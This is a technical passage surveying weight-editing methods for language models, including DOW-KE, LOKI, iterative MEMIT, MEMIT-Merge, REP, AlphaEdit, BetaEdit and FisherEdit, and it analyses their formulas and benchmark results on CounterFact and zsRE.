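DOW-KE had the highest combined score in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, where BLUE scored 89.5 and DOW-KE 87.7. Chen and colleagues took the figures for every rival method except FE from earlier papers, and they included BLUE only in combination with AlphaEdit. In the BLUE paper, MEMIT with BLUE reached 99.6%, 94.1% and 83.8% on the same kind of test with Llama 3, for a combined score of 92.0, which is higher than DOW-KE's. That figure is uncertain,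 because the paper gives identical CounterFact results for PMET with BLUE, and one of the two rows may be a copying error. On zsRE, DOW-KE scored higher than both versions of BLUE. DOW-KE therefore has a clear advantage over AlphaEdit, but its lead over a good two-stage method is small and depends on the test.

### LOKI: choosing the layers as well

*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) goes further and drops both the fixed layers and the formula for $B$. For each new fact, LOKI runs the prompt through the model once and scores every layer. A layer scores highly if its activations have a strong statistical dependence on the model's final-layer output and only a weak one on the input. LOKI then adjusts $W$ in the highest-scoring layers by gradient descent on the new answer. To protect old knowledge, it limits the size of the change and uses a projection computed from $W$ itself.

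After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, made one at a time, LOKI scored 91% on efficacy, 87% on generalization and 88% on specificity. It averaged 89%, compared with 76% for AlphaEdit, while MEMIT failed completely. On Mistral 7B, LOKI averaged 87% and AlphaEdit 76%.

The choice of layers strongly affected generalization, which was 63% when Eskandar and colleagues kept the projection but used AlphaEdit's fixed layers 4 to 8, and 87% when LOKI chose the layers. LOKI mostly picked late layers, where MEMIT had performed badly in Meng and colleagues' test. Both findings could hold because MEMIT writes only at the subject's last token, and by the late layers, attention has already copied much of the information about the subject to the end of the prompt. LOKI's gradient can change what a layer does at any position, including the one where the model produces its answer. However, LOKI ties the edit less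 closely to the subject, because it lets the optimizer determine which inputs an update responds to, whereas DOW-KE fixes them in advance.

Direct optimization also suits long answers. Eskandar and colleagues tested this with SelfCheckGPT, a dataset for correcting passages that a model has made up. They measured perplexity on the corrected text, where a perfect score is 1. After 100 edits, LOKI scored 1.03 and AlphaEdit scored 5.04. After 600 edits, LOKI's perplexity was 1.14, while AlphaEdit's had risen to about 9,000.

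### How this differs from plain fine-tuning

Training the weights directly on the new answer is fine-tuning, and the two-stage methods became popular because fine-tuning did so much damage. In the LOKI experiments, plain fine-tuning learned new facts far better than MEMIT or ROME, with 83% efficacy and 80% generalization after 1,000 edits to Llama 3. But specificity had dropped to 11%, because gradient descent on its own does nothing to preserve other facts.

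LOKI's protections account for most of the difference. Without the projection, the choice of layers, or a small extra term in the loss, the same procedure scored 66% on efficacy and 20% on specificity. Adding only the projection raised these to 78% and 85%. Chen and colleagues also mention LocFT-BF, a 2026 method by Yang and colleagues that uses ordinary fine-tuning but updates only selected weights and trains on all the edits together instead of finishing each one in turn.

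### What the two-stage design offers in return

Once the intermediate targets exist, the Spread stage needs only one matrix calculation per layer for the whole batch, with no gradients or learning rate. The search for each target is also independent of the others, whereas DOW-KE learns all the facts in a batch together. DOW-KE has to run the whole batch through the model to calculate each step, and must start again if one fact changes.

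For single edits, the speed advantage disappears. Eskandar and colleagues measured 17.6 seconds per edit for LOKI and 20.2 for AlphaEdit on SelfCheckGPT, not counting preparation. They estimate that MEMIT and AlphaEdit need about 56 hours of preparation on one GPU for Llama 3, while LOKI needs none. Most of those hours go into collecting far more keys than the formula requires, so the preparation time is a weaker argument against the two-stage design than it first appears. DOW-KE uses the same kind of key statistics, so dropping the target does not by itself remove the preparation.

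The target also helps researchers find where a MEMIT edit failed. They can insert the target by hand to see whether it produces the new answer, then check how close the edited weights come to it. With LOKI, they have only the final answer, which shows that an edit has failed but not where. A target also makes a simple repair possible, which is to run both stages again on the edited model, starting from whatever the first pass left undone.

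## Which stage is at fault when an edit does not take?

When an edit fails, the model goes on answering "Apple", and the answer alone gives no clue to the cause. There are at least four possibilities:

1. The target does not produce the new object. The search ran out of steps or reached its norm limit, so the model fails to answer "Honda" even with the target inserted by hand.
2. The edited weights do not produce the target. The vector works when inserted, but the Spread stage wrote too little of it or wrote it in the wrong direction.
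3. A new wording yields a different key. The edit works for "iPad", but after "Apple's tablet" the matrix $W$ returns little of the change.
4. Two edits share nearly the same key. Each would work alone, but $W$ can't return two values for one key.

### Running the edit again

Baghel and colleagues propose a remedy, iterative editing, which repeats the whole edit on the model that the previous pass produced. In each pass, the Optimization stage searches for a new target, starting from the current hidden state, and the Spread stage writes it. The passes stop when the edited weights make the new objects about as likely as the inserted targets do.

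They compare the two by perplexity. The perplexity of a single word is one divided by its probability, so it is 1 for a word the model is certain of, 2 for a word with a probability of 50%, and 100 for a word with a probability of 1%. For a batch of $m$ edits they take the average:

$$p(\theta,h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{P_{\theta,h}[o_i^{*}\mid x_i]}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $h$ for the hidden state at the subject's last token in the last edited layer, and $x_i$ for the prompt of edit $i$. Pass $k$ starts with the weights $\theta_k$, finds the targets $z_k$, and ends with new weights $\theta_{k+1}$, which produce hidden states $h_{k+1}$ of their own. The editing stops when

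$$\big|\,p(\theta_{k+1},h_{k+1})-p(\theta_k,z_k)\,\big|\le 1$$

This average depends heavily on the worst edits. In a batch of 1,000, one new object with a probability of one in ten million adds 10,000 to the average, even if the other 999 edits are perfect. If the targets have a perplexity of 1.02, the rule therefore doesn't let the passes stop while any new object has a probability much below 0.1%. But it would let them stop if every new object had a probability of just 50%.

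The average can also jump when few of the edits have changed much. In one run of PMET on 960 facts in GPT-J, it rose from 1.31 after the first pass to 219.70 after the second, then fell to 2.25 after the third, while efficacy stayed at 99%. A single object with a probability of about one in 210,000 would explain the jump.

### What the extra passes achieve

Baghel and colleagues ran the methods in EasyEdit with its default settings. For each combination of method and model, they drew three non-overlapping sets of 1,000 facts, allowed up to ten passes, and averaged the results. They first tested ROME, MEMIT and PMET on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The latest version of the paper adds AlphaEdit and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table compares accuracy (not success) on CounterFact after the first and last passes.

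| Model and method | Passes | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4 | 79.0% → 99.7% | 22.0% → 35.7% | 75.0% → 68.7% | 42.7 → 56.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 10 | 21.7% → 99.3% | 3.0% → 24.7% | 91.7% → 75.3% | 8.3 → 47.0 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 2 | 99.0% → 99.3% | 75.0% → 80.7% | 69.3% → 66.3% | 77.7 → 79.0 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 3 | 98.0% → 99.0% | 76.0% → 76.7% | 68.3% → 68.3% | 77.7 → 78.3 |
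| Llama 2, MEMIT | 2 | 91.7% → 14.3% | 70.3% → 9.7% | 29.3% → 6.7% | 50.7 → 9.0 |
| Llama 2, PMET | 2 | 94.3% → 95.3% | 68.3% → 70.0% | 76.3% → 75.3% | 77.3 → 78.0 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 2 | 94.3% → 100% | 47.7% → 67.7% | 59.0% → 51.7% | 61.7 → 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1, MEMIT | 3 | 96.3% → 100% | 52.7% → 68.7% | 81.0% → 74.7% | 72.3 → 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit | 3 | 94.7% → 100% | 50.3% → 68.0% | 76.0% → 67.3% | 69.0 → 76.0 |

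In GPT-2 XL, a single pass failed to write a fifth of MEMIT's edits and most of PMET's, but the extra passes successfully wrote nearly all of them. MEMIT reached 98.7% efficacy after the second pass. The third and fourth passes added one point of efficacy but lowered specificity by about 1.7 points, so someone who cares about neighbouring facts might prefer to stop at two. In GPT-J, there was little room for improvement because almost every edit had worked the first time. AlphaEdit gained 18 to 20 points on paraphrases but lost 7 to 9 points in specificity, despite its filter for old knowledge.

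The trade was worse on zsRE. There, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL went from 69.0% to 100% efficacy in three passes, but specificity fell from 32.3% to 23.3% and the combined score slipped from 48.3 to 46.7. The stopping rule can't detect this because it measures only the new facts. (Adding a neighbouring fact to the search, the other proposal in the same paper, is meant to limit such damage.)

MEMIT on Llama 2 broke down on the second pass. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 42 to about 9,400, and the model gave the new answer to only 14.3% of the prompts. Specificity had already fallen to 29.3% after the first pass. PMET ran for five passes on the same model without harm, so Baghel and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of model and method rather than to iteration. ROME makes its 1,000 edits one after another, which ruined every model during the first pass, and further passes did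 not repair them.

A different stopping rule would have avoided the collapse on Llama 2. Baghel and colleagues also tried a rule that stops as soon as the perplexity gap widens and restores the previous weights. On CounterFact, this rule stopped too early for PMET on GPT-J, which lowered the combined score by less than one point, and they preferred their own rule. However, their comparison left out the runs that collapsed. For MEMIT on Llama 2, the gap widened from 199 to 4,664 on the second pass, so this rule would have kept the first edit, which had 91.7% efficacy.

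An edit can also satisfy the chosen rule and still fail. When PMET edited one set of facts in Llama 3.1, the gap shrank to 0.06 after three passes. The new object was then more likely than the old one for 98% of the prompts, but it was the top prediction for only 1%. Two very large averages are unlikely to agree so closely by chance, so the search probably did make the new objects likely, but after a slightly different sequence of tokens from the one in the test. The stray start-of-text marker that Lut-hub found in EasyEdit's PMET could cause the mismatch, though this is only a guess about the Llama 3.1 run.

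### Is the Spread stage to blame?

Baghel and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to repeating the Spread stage. Their reason is that the perplexity of the target hardly changes between passes, while the perplexity under the edited weights falls steeply. That is true of MEMIT on GPT-2 XL but not of PMET on the same model:

| Pass | MEMIT, target inserted | MEMIT, edited weights | PMET, target inserted | PMET, edited weights |
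|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 11,361 | 12,599 | 116,385 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 78 | 1,333 | 26,853 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 10 | 98 | 5,123 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 16 | 2,046 |
| 10 | – | – | 1.3 | 1.7 |

For MEMIT, the target's low perplexity is the important evidence, rather than its steadiness, since a bad target's perplexity could be just as steady. Each edit's perplexity is at least 1, so an average of 1.04 over 1,000 edits means the perplexities add up to only 40 more than the minimum of 1,000. A target that gives its object a probability of 50% or less has a perplexity of at least 2, which adds at least 1 to that excess. At most about 40 targets can therefore have been that weak, yet about 210 edits failed. So at least about 170 of the failures must have arisen after the search had found a good target.

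Conflicts between edits to the same subject can't explain many of these failures either. CounterFact has about 1,500 more records than subjects, so a random set of 1,000 records should contain only about three pairs that share a subject. The Spread stage is therefore the most likely cause, which is consistent with the gap Liu and colleagues measured between MEMIT's target and what the edited layers of Llama 3 produce.

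With PMET, the search itself was failing. A target perplexity of 12,599 means that for at least some facts, the new object stayed extremely unlikely even with the target in place. We can't tell how many from the average, because a few very bad targets would be enough to make it that high. The targets then improved with every pass. One likely reason is that each search starts from a partly edited model and gets a fresh norm limit, so several passes can go further than a single search is allowed to. This would also fit the stuck searches that Li and colleagues reported when they designed PMET.

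If incomplete writing were the whole problem for MEMIT, repeating the Spread stage alone should solve it. Baghel and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL, keeping the targets from the first pass:

| Pass | Efficacy, Spread stage alone | Text perplexity | Efficacy, both stages | Text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 58 | 79.0% | 59 |
| 2 | 89% | 84 | 98.7% | 60 |
| 3 | 68% | 175 | 99.3% | 62 |
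| 4 | 41% | 349 | 99.7% | 62 |
| 5 | 20% | 602 | 99.7% | 63 |

They attribute the decline to overfitting from "repeated use of the same update". If their program added the same correction on every pass without measuring how much was still missing, the hidden state would approach its target and then overshoot it, which would produce this rise and fall. But if the program did measure the remaining gap, the decline suggests that the old target no longer suited the changed model. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the new searches help.

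A new search may help by focusing the next update on the edits that failed. ROME's code stops searching once the loss is low, and if MEMIT's code does the same, a fact that the model already answers correctly will need almost no further correction.

Baghel and colleagues also found that the edits that had failed after MEMIT's first pass then improved faster than the rest, which they again credit to the Spread stage. This evidence is weaker because edits that already work have little room to improve. Every pass also ran both stages, so the result can't show which one helped.

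Even for MEMIT, an edit may fail partly because of how the stages fit together. A target can pass every test when inserted by hand and still be hard for the edited layers to produce.

### Several facts about one subject

Random samples from CounterFact seldom contain two edits to one subject, but real updates often do. When someone changes jobs, their employer, city and title may all change. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested this case with 100 invented facts about one person, John Smith, written in the form "John's father is Bob". For comparison, they kept the same relations and objects but gave every fact a different subject.

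MEMIT wrote 99% to 100% of the facts in a batch of 100 when they had different subjects, but only 27% to 38% when they were all about John Smith. Its success rate dropped sharply with just two facts about the same subject in a batch, and was below half with ten. Capped fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on keys, did about as well with one subject as with many, although it learned only 23% to 73% of the facts.

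MEMIT's formula for two edits with a shared key extends to any number and shows what goes wrong. For $n$ edits with the residuals $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and $s=k^TC_0^{-1}k$ as before, a single matrix adds

$$\Delta k=\frac{ns}{1+ns}\,\bar r,\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i$$

For $s=1.25$ and 100 edits, the update writes 99% of the average residual. The Spread stage meets its objective almost exactly, but the average of 100 vectors, each for a different answer, is not a useful vector. If the residuals were perpendicular, each fact would get about 1% of the change it needs, or 36% if there were only two facts. Real residuals for one person probably have something in common, so each fact would get more than this.

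Keys that are close but not identical can also conflict. Dong and colleagues also edited the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with batches in which the average distance between keys was 0, 10 or 25. The closer the keys were, the fewer edits succeeded. Spreading the change over more layers wouldn't remove the conflict, because a shared name produces a shared key in every edited layer.

Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, groups the edits by subject and runs one search for each group. For $n$ facts about one subject, with the prompts $p_1,\dots,p_n$, it looks for a single vector $z$ that makes all the new objects likely:

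$$z=\arg\max_{h}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{h}\big[o_i^{*}\mid p_i\big]$$

The Spread stage then has one target to write for each key, and the rest of MEMIT stays the same. These are the efficacy scores for batches of 100 edits:

| Model | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject | MEMIT, different subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 30% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-J | 27% | 51% | 100% |
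| Llama 3, 8 billion | 38% | 71% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31% | 67% | 99% |

MEMIT-Merge roughly doubled the number of successful edits but still failed to write 29% to 49% of the facts. In smaller batches, more than 90% of its edits succeeded, compared with about half for MEMIT. When the facts all have different subjects, each group contains a single fact, so the two methods perform alike.

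The change moves the conflict from the Spread stage to the Optimization stage. Gradient descent can then search for a single vector that leads to "basketball" when the question is about John Smith's sport and to "England" when it is about where he comes from. An average of separately chosen vectors would do both only by chance. But one vector of limited length now has to work for 100 questions, and the remaining failures may mean that no such vector exists within the limit. Inserting the merged target by hand would show whether that is the reason.

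Specificity stayed at 98% to 100% with MEMIT-Merge. Plain MEMIT scored equally high on the John Smith facts, which Dong and colleagues attribute to its low success rate, since the failed edits left the model almost unchanged. But MEMIT-Merge wrote about twice as many facts with no loss of specificity. A better explanation seems to be that a batch about one person changes the output for only one key, and affects other subjects only as far as their keys overlap with that one.

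### One subject under several names

After four passes of MEMIT, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.7% of the original prompts but only 35.7% of the paraphrases. More passes won't close this gap, because both stages work from the original prompt. Part of the cause may be the key, which changes from $k$ to some other vector $q$ when the text refers to the subject in another way. A ROME edit then supplies a share of the intended change that is proportional to $k^{T}C^{-1}q$. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this quantity the whitened similarity of the two keys and measure it in Llama 2 for 100 CounterFact facts. They scale it so that the original key scores 1, so it roughly measures how much of the edit each new wording receives.

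They changed the text in three separate ways: they had GPT-4o mini rewrite each subject's name ten times (for example, "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia"), shuffled the tokens of the name, or placed 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt. Rewriting or shuffling the name generally lowered the similarity to less than 0.4, in some cases to the level of random keys. With the unrelated text added, the similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Averaging the key over a few short prefixes, as ROME and MEMIT do, evidently covers only a small part of this variation.

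A low similarity doesn't always make the edit fail. Suppose that Apple and Honda are the only possible answers and that the unedited model gives Honda a probability of 10%. Raising this to 90% adds 4.4 to Honda's log-odds. If a reworded name receives 40% of the edit, Honda's log-odds rise by only 1.8 on the reworded prompt, which brings its probability to 39%. But an edit that raises Honda to 99% on the original prompt adds 6.8, and 40% of that brings Honda to 63% on the reworded prompt. The example assumes that the later layers respond in proportion to the change, a simplification that Yan and colleagues also use in their derivation.

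A stronger target can therefore make up for a poor key, but it also increases the effect on every unrelated key that overlaps with $k$. Yan and colleagues express this as two limits on similarity to $k$, a minimum for all wordings of the same subject and a maximum for everything else. Both limits fall as the target gets longer. No target length can satisfy both if some unrelated text has a key closer to $k$ than a rewording of the subject does.

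A search of about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text found that unrelated keys can be very close. The key for Michael Jordan was very similar to the key at the end of a passage about "Kobe", and the key for the BMW Z3 to one at "The Toyota Celica". These matches show why one can't simply make an edit respond to a wider range of keys. But they are the closest matches in a very large sample, so they don't show that a typical edit to Michael Jordan changes much about Kobe Bryant.

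In single edits to Llama 2, ROME produced the new answer for all the original prompts but for only 61% of those with a rewritten name. MEMIT's success rate was 73%, perhaps because a name's key may change a lot in one layer but less in another. When the name's tokens were shuffled, ROME's success rate was 13%, though this is a harsh test because a scrambled name may mean nothing to the model.

The remedy that Yan and colleagues propose is called Robust Edit Pathway (REP). It adds a small trained module, an adapter, between the key and $W$:

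$$\hat k=f_{gate}(k)\,f_{proj}(k)+k$$

The projection $f_{proj}$ moves the keys of other wordings towards the key that the edit used. The gate $f_{gate}$ scores each token, and the adapter leaves the key unchanged if the score is below 0.9, which protects other subjects. Training raises the whitened similarity between the adjusted keys and the edit's key, and a second loss term keeps the edit's own key in place. Early versions raised the similarity just by making the keys longer, so Yan and colleagues normalised their length. The training uses rewritten names and contexts but not the new object, so the adapter doesn't learn the fact itself.

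These are the results for ROME on Llama 2, separated by whether the adapter had met the test wording during training:

| Change to the prompt | Wordings from training | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten name | 61.0% → 88.0% | 62.6% → 75.5% |
| Shuffled name | 13.0% → 59.9% | 13.7% → 28.7% |
| Long text before the prompt | 89.8% → 91.7% | 89.8% → 91.3% |

The paper's largest gain, 66.4 points, is for EMMET with shuffled names that the adapter had seen in training. For rewritten names it had not seen, the four methods tested gained between 11 and 22 points. Specificity fell by at most 1.6 points. So the adapter generalizes to new names, but much of its benefit depends on having the right rewordings in advance. The adapter also adds a component to the model, whereas ROME and MEMIT only change existing weights. The tests covered only one edit at a time.

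On ordinary paraphrases, the adapter raised ROME's success only from 63.8% to 66.9%. These paraphrases mostly reword the question and keep the subject's name, so the key was probably not the main cause of the failures. The target may be responsible. The Optimization stage tunes it so that "Honda" follows "is produced by", adding random text before the prompt but never rewording the question. Later layers may then fail to retrieve "Honda" when the prompt asks which company makes the iPad, even if the edited matrix returns the target exactly.

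## Can the Spread stage leave old knowledge untouched?

Extra passes, larger shares and a lower $\lambda$ all write new facts more strongly, but they also tend to damage neighbouring facts. ROME and MEMIT only penalise changes to the outputs for preserved keys, whereas AlphaEdit, the method of Fang and colleagues, fits the new facts using only weight changes that leave those outputs unchanged.

### The null space in two dimensions

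Take keys with two entries again, and suppose that every preserved key is a multiple of $(1,0)$. A change to $W$ leaves their outputs alone as long as its first column is zero, because the second column only multiplies the second entry of a key. The direction $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to every preserved key, is the null space of $K_0$. (Strictly, it is the left null space.)

In the earlier example, the subject's key was $(1,1)$ and the residual was $(0,2)$. The update

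$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

adds $(0,2)$ to the output for $(1,1)$ and nothing to the output for $(1,0)$. It writes the whole residual and disturbs no preserved key. This is possible because part of the subject's key lies in a direction that no preserved key uses.

For real keys, AlphaEdit finds such directions from the key covariance $C=K_0K_0^T$:

1. Compute the eigenvectors of $C$ and their eigenvalues. The eigenvalue of a unit eigenvector $u$ is $u^TCu=\|K_0^Tu\|^2$, the sum of the squared components of all the preserved keys along $u$. If it is zero, every preserved key is perpendicular to $u$.
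2. Keep only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero, and put them side by side in a matrix $\hat U$.
3. Form the projector $P=\hat U\hat U^T$, which removes from any vector everything outside the null space.

In the example, $P$ sets the first entry of a key to zero and keeps the second. Since $PK_0=0$, any update multiplied by $P$ satisfies

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0+\Delta(PK_0)=WK_0$$

This holds for any $\Delta$, so the editor no longer needs a penalty for disturbing the preserved keys. The projector doesn't depend on the new facts, so it only has to be computed once per layer.

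### AlphaEdit's update

With the projector in place, Fang and colleagues minimise

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|_F^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|_F^2+\|\Delta P\|_F^2$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited in earlier batches. The middle term keeps the outputs for those keys steady, and the last one limits the size of the update. The solution is

$$\Delta_{\text{Alpha}}=RK_1^{T}P\,(K_pK_p^{T}P+K_1K_1^{T}P+I)^{-1}$$

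It has the same form as MEMIT's formula. $P$ now multiplies the keys, and the identity matrix replaces the weighted key covariance.

For a single edit with no earlier ones, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta_{\text{Alpha}}=\frac{r\,(Pk)^{T}}{1+\|Pk\|^2}$$

so the matrix writes a share $\|Pk\|^2/(1+\|Pk\|^2)$ of the residual. In the example, $Pk=(0,1)$ and the share is one half. Only the part of the key inside the null space counts.

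### The original results and a replication

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 on three models. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiment with the published code. The table gives efficacy, generalization and specificity on CounterFact, all measured by success.

| Model | Specificity before editing | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit, repeated |
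|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 89.5% | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 99.3 / 93.4 / 69.0 |
| GPT-J | 83.1% | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 99.8 / 96.1 / 75.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.5% | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 | 99.5 / 94.6 / 66.1 |

These scores held up well, and those on zsRE came within about two points. AlphaEdit clearly beat MEMIT in this test, but its edits still affected old knowledge, with specificity in Llama 3 falling by more than 20 points. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the keys in $K_0$, and those may not include the keys of CounterFact's neighbours.

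Suresh and Hariharan measured the fluency of the edited models' text as 8% to 15% lower than in the original report. They found a likely fault in the program, which mishandles batches of prompts with different lengths. Avoiding the fault brought the unedited models closer to the published scores, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. It is still unclear whether the code or the editing is responsible.

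The method also worked on some newer models. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B and 97.5% on Llama 3.2 3B, and specificity on Qwen2.5 fell only four points. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit, because the unedited model already preferred the false object in 46% of cases, which is close to chance and suggests that the test wasn't working. For Gemma 2, where efficacy reached 45%, Suresh and Hariharan suspect an extra normalization step that rescales the MLP's output, and argue that it undermines the null-space projection. But this step comes after $W$, so if the outputs of $W$ for the preserved keys don't change, their rescaled versions don't either. The step is more likely to interfere with writing new facts, and it could do the same in MEMIT.

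Fang and colleagues tested general abilities up to 3,000 edits and found no loss, while the rival methods had collapsed by 2,000. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000. Llama 3 stayed fairly stable at first, but declined on several tasks after about 5,000 to 7,000 edits. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

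Suresh and Hariharan's efficacy figures for long runs are harder to interpret. All four models tested scored 48% or 49% after 5,000 edits, yet GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000. Only about 217 of the 10,000 edits had failed by then, so even if all of those were among the first 5,000, at least 95% of the first 5,000 were working. Lost facts don't normally return, so an error in the 5,000-edit measurement seems more likely than a recovery. The 69.4% figure for Llama 3 at 10,000 edits is more reliable, because Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) had measured 66.8% in a similar test in *EvoEdit*.

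### A null space that is only approximate

ROME's formula uses the inverse of $C$, which exists only if none of $C$'s eigenvalues are zero, but AlphaEdit needs some of them to be zero. The usual sample is large enough to make $C$ invertible, so $C$ normally has no null space for AlphaEdit to use.

Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. $PK_0$ is then small but not zero, and each edit changes the preserved outputs slightly. If $\tau$ is the threshold, the projected update satisfies

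$$\|\Delta PK_0\|_F^2\;\le\;\tau\,\|\Delta P\|_F^2$$

because no direction that $P$ lets through has an eigenvalue above $\tau$. (If $C$ is an average over the sample, as in MEMIT's programs, the bound applies to the average squared change per key.) This is a much weaker guarantee than zero, because it allows more disturbance as the total update grows.

The two-dimensional example shows that the approximation can preserve old outputs less well than ROME. Restoring the fifth preserved key, $(0,1)$, makes the eigenvalues 4 and 1. With a threshold of 2, the projector and the exact edit are the same as before, but the edit now moves the output for the fifth key by 2. The preservation error is 4, compared with 3.2 for ROME. Completely protecting the common direction forces the whole change into the rarer one, where the error is no longer counted.

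*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured this effect in Llama 3 over 2,000 CounterFact edits. It calls the change in the outputs for $K_0$ "knowledge leakage". AlphaEdit's leakage grew as the edits accumulated and was often larger than MEMIT's, although MEMIT offers no guarantee against it.

They then compared the methods over longer runs, making one edit at a time, and added a term to MEMIT that accounts for earlier edits, as AlphaEdit's does. Efficacy here means accuracy, not success.

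| Model and method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3, BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, MEMIT | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
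| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

With that term, MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit on Llama 3 and Qwen3, so some of AlphaEdit's original lead may have come from protecting earlier edits rather than from the projection. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit stayed well ahead, so the projection can still help. Protecting earlier edits also helps a model's general abilities, for reasons covered with the other causes of decline over many edits.

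BetaEdit restores the penalty that AlphaEdit removed. For a first batch, its update is

$$\Delta=RK_1^{T}P\,\big(\lambda_2I+(K_1K_1^{T}+\lambda_1K_0K_0^{T})P\big)^{-1}$$

where $\lambda_1$ weighs the disturbance to preserved keys and $\lambda_2$ limits the size of the update. If the null space were exact, $K_0K_0^TP$ would be zero and the new term would do nothing. In practice, when Liu and colleagues left it out, efficacy after 5,000 CounterFact edits fell to zero on both Llama 3 and Qwen3. A weight of 10 was still too low for Llama 3, while 10,000 gave high specificity but held back the new facts. The projection had not removed the need to choose $\lambda$.

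### What does the preserving?

AlphaEdit's projector removes very little, which helps explain the leakage. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the projector in Llama 3 was nearly identical to the identity matrix. A key in this model has 14,336 entries, and only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the threshold. AlphaEdit protects those directions completely. In the others, it drops MEMIT's penalty for disturbing preserved keys and relies on the general limit on the update's size.

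Yang and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of the projector, the strength of that limit and the eigenvalue threshold. Their CounterFact experiments used 975 edits in batches of 100.

At most strengths of the size penalty, removing the projector barely changed the curves for efficacy, generalization and specificity. Changing the strength of the penalty had a large effect. At $10^{-5}$, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude from batch to batch and the edits failed. At $10^{-3}$ and above, the size of the updates stayed bounded.

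Yang and colleagues conclude that the size penalty accounts for most of AlphaEdit's robustness. This is true in the sense that editing fails when the penalty is too weak, but once it is strong enough, its exact strength matters little. For strengths between $10^{-3}$ and 1, the average of efficacy, generalization and specificity varied by 0.8 points on Llama 3 and by 1.6 on Qwen2.5.

Lowering the threshold makes AlphaEdit's projector remove more directions. This raised specificity, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply. The result suggests that a weak projector is not AlphaEdit's only fault, since otherwise the change should have improved preservation with little loss in the other two.

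The alternative that Yang and colleagues propose, FisherEdit, has no projector and uses no preserved keys. It minimises

$$\|\Delta K_1-R\|_F^2+\|\Delta K_p\|_F^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

$F_{ij}$ estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to one weight. It is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, averaged over 1,000 MMLU questions. A change to a sensitive weight then carries a larger penalty than an equal change to an insensitive one. The key covariance can't make this distinction, because it records how often the layer uses an input direction without measuring whether a change there would affect the answer.

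These are the CounterFact results for Llama 3:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, usual strength (1) | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% | 87.7 |
| AlphaEdit, strength $10^{-3}$ | 99.9% | 90.8% | 75.0% | 88.5 |
| Same penalty on every weight, no projector | 99.9% | 91.0% | 72.2% | 87.7 |
| FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% | 88.8 |

The method in the third row penalizes large updates and uses no information about what the model should preserve, apart from the earlier edits. It is fairer to compare it with AlphaEdit at strength $10^{-3}$, which it also uses, than with AlphaEdit at the usual strength. As described, the two methods at $10^{-3}$ differ only in the projector, and specificity is 2.7 points higher with it. The projector therefore seems to make a small contribution, though a larger one than the nearly coinciding curves suggest.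 The third row's average equals that of AlphaEdit at the usual strength, which supports the view that the projector does little, but that comparison also involves a difference in strength.

FisherEdit's advantage is also small. Over three runs with the edits in different orders, it averaged 88.8 and AlphaEdit averaged 87.9. Almost all of the difference came from generalization, while specificity was 73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit. The clearest practical gain is in preparation time, which fell from 10.8 hours to 18 minutes. None of these experiments went beyond 1,000 edits, so they don't test whether a plain size penalty would still be enough at 5,000, where Liu and colleagues found AlphaEdit had failed on Llama 3.

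### Adding earlier edits to the protected directions

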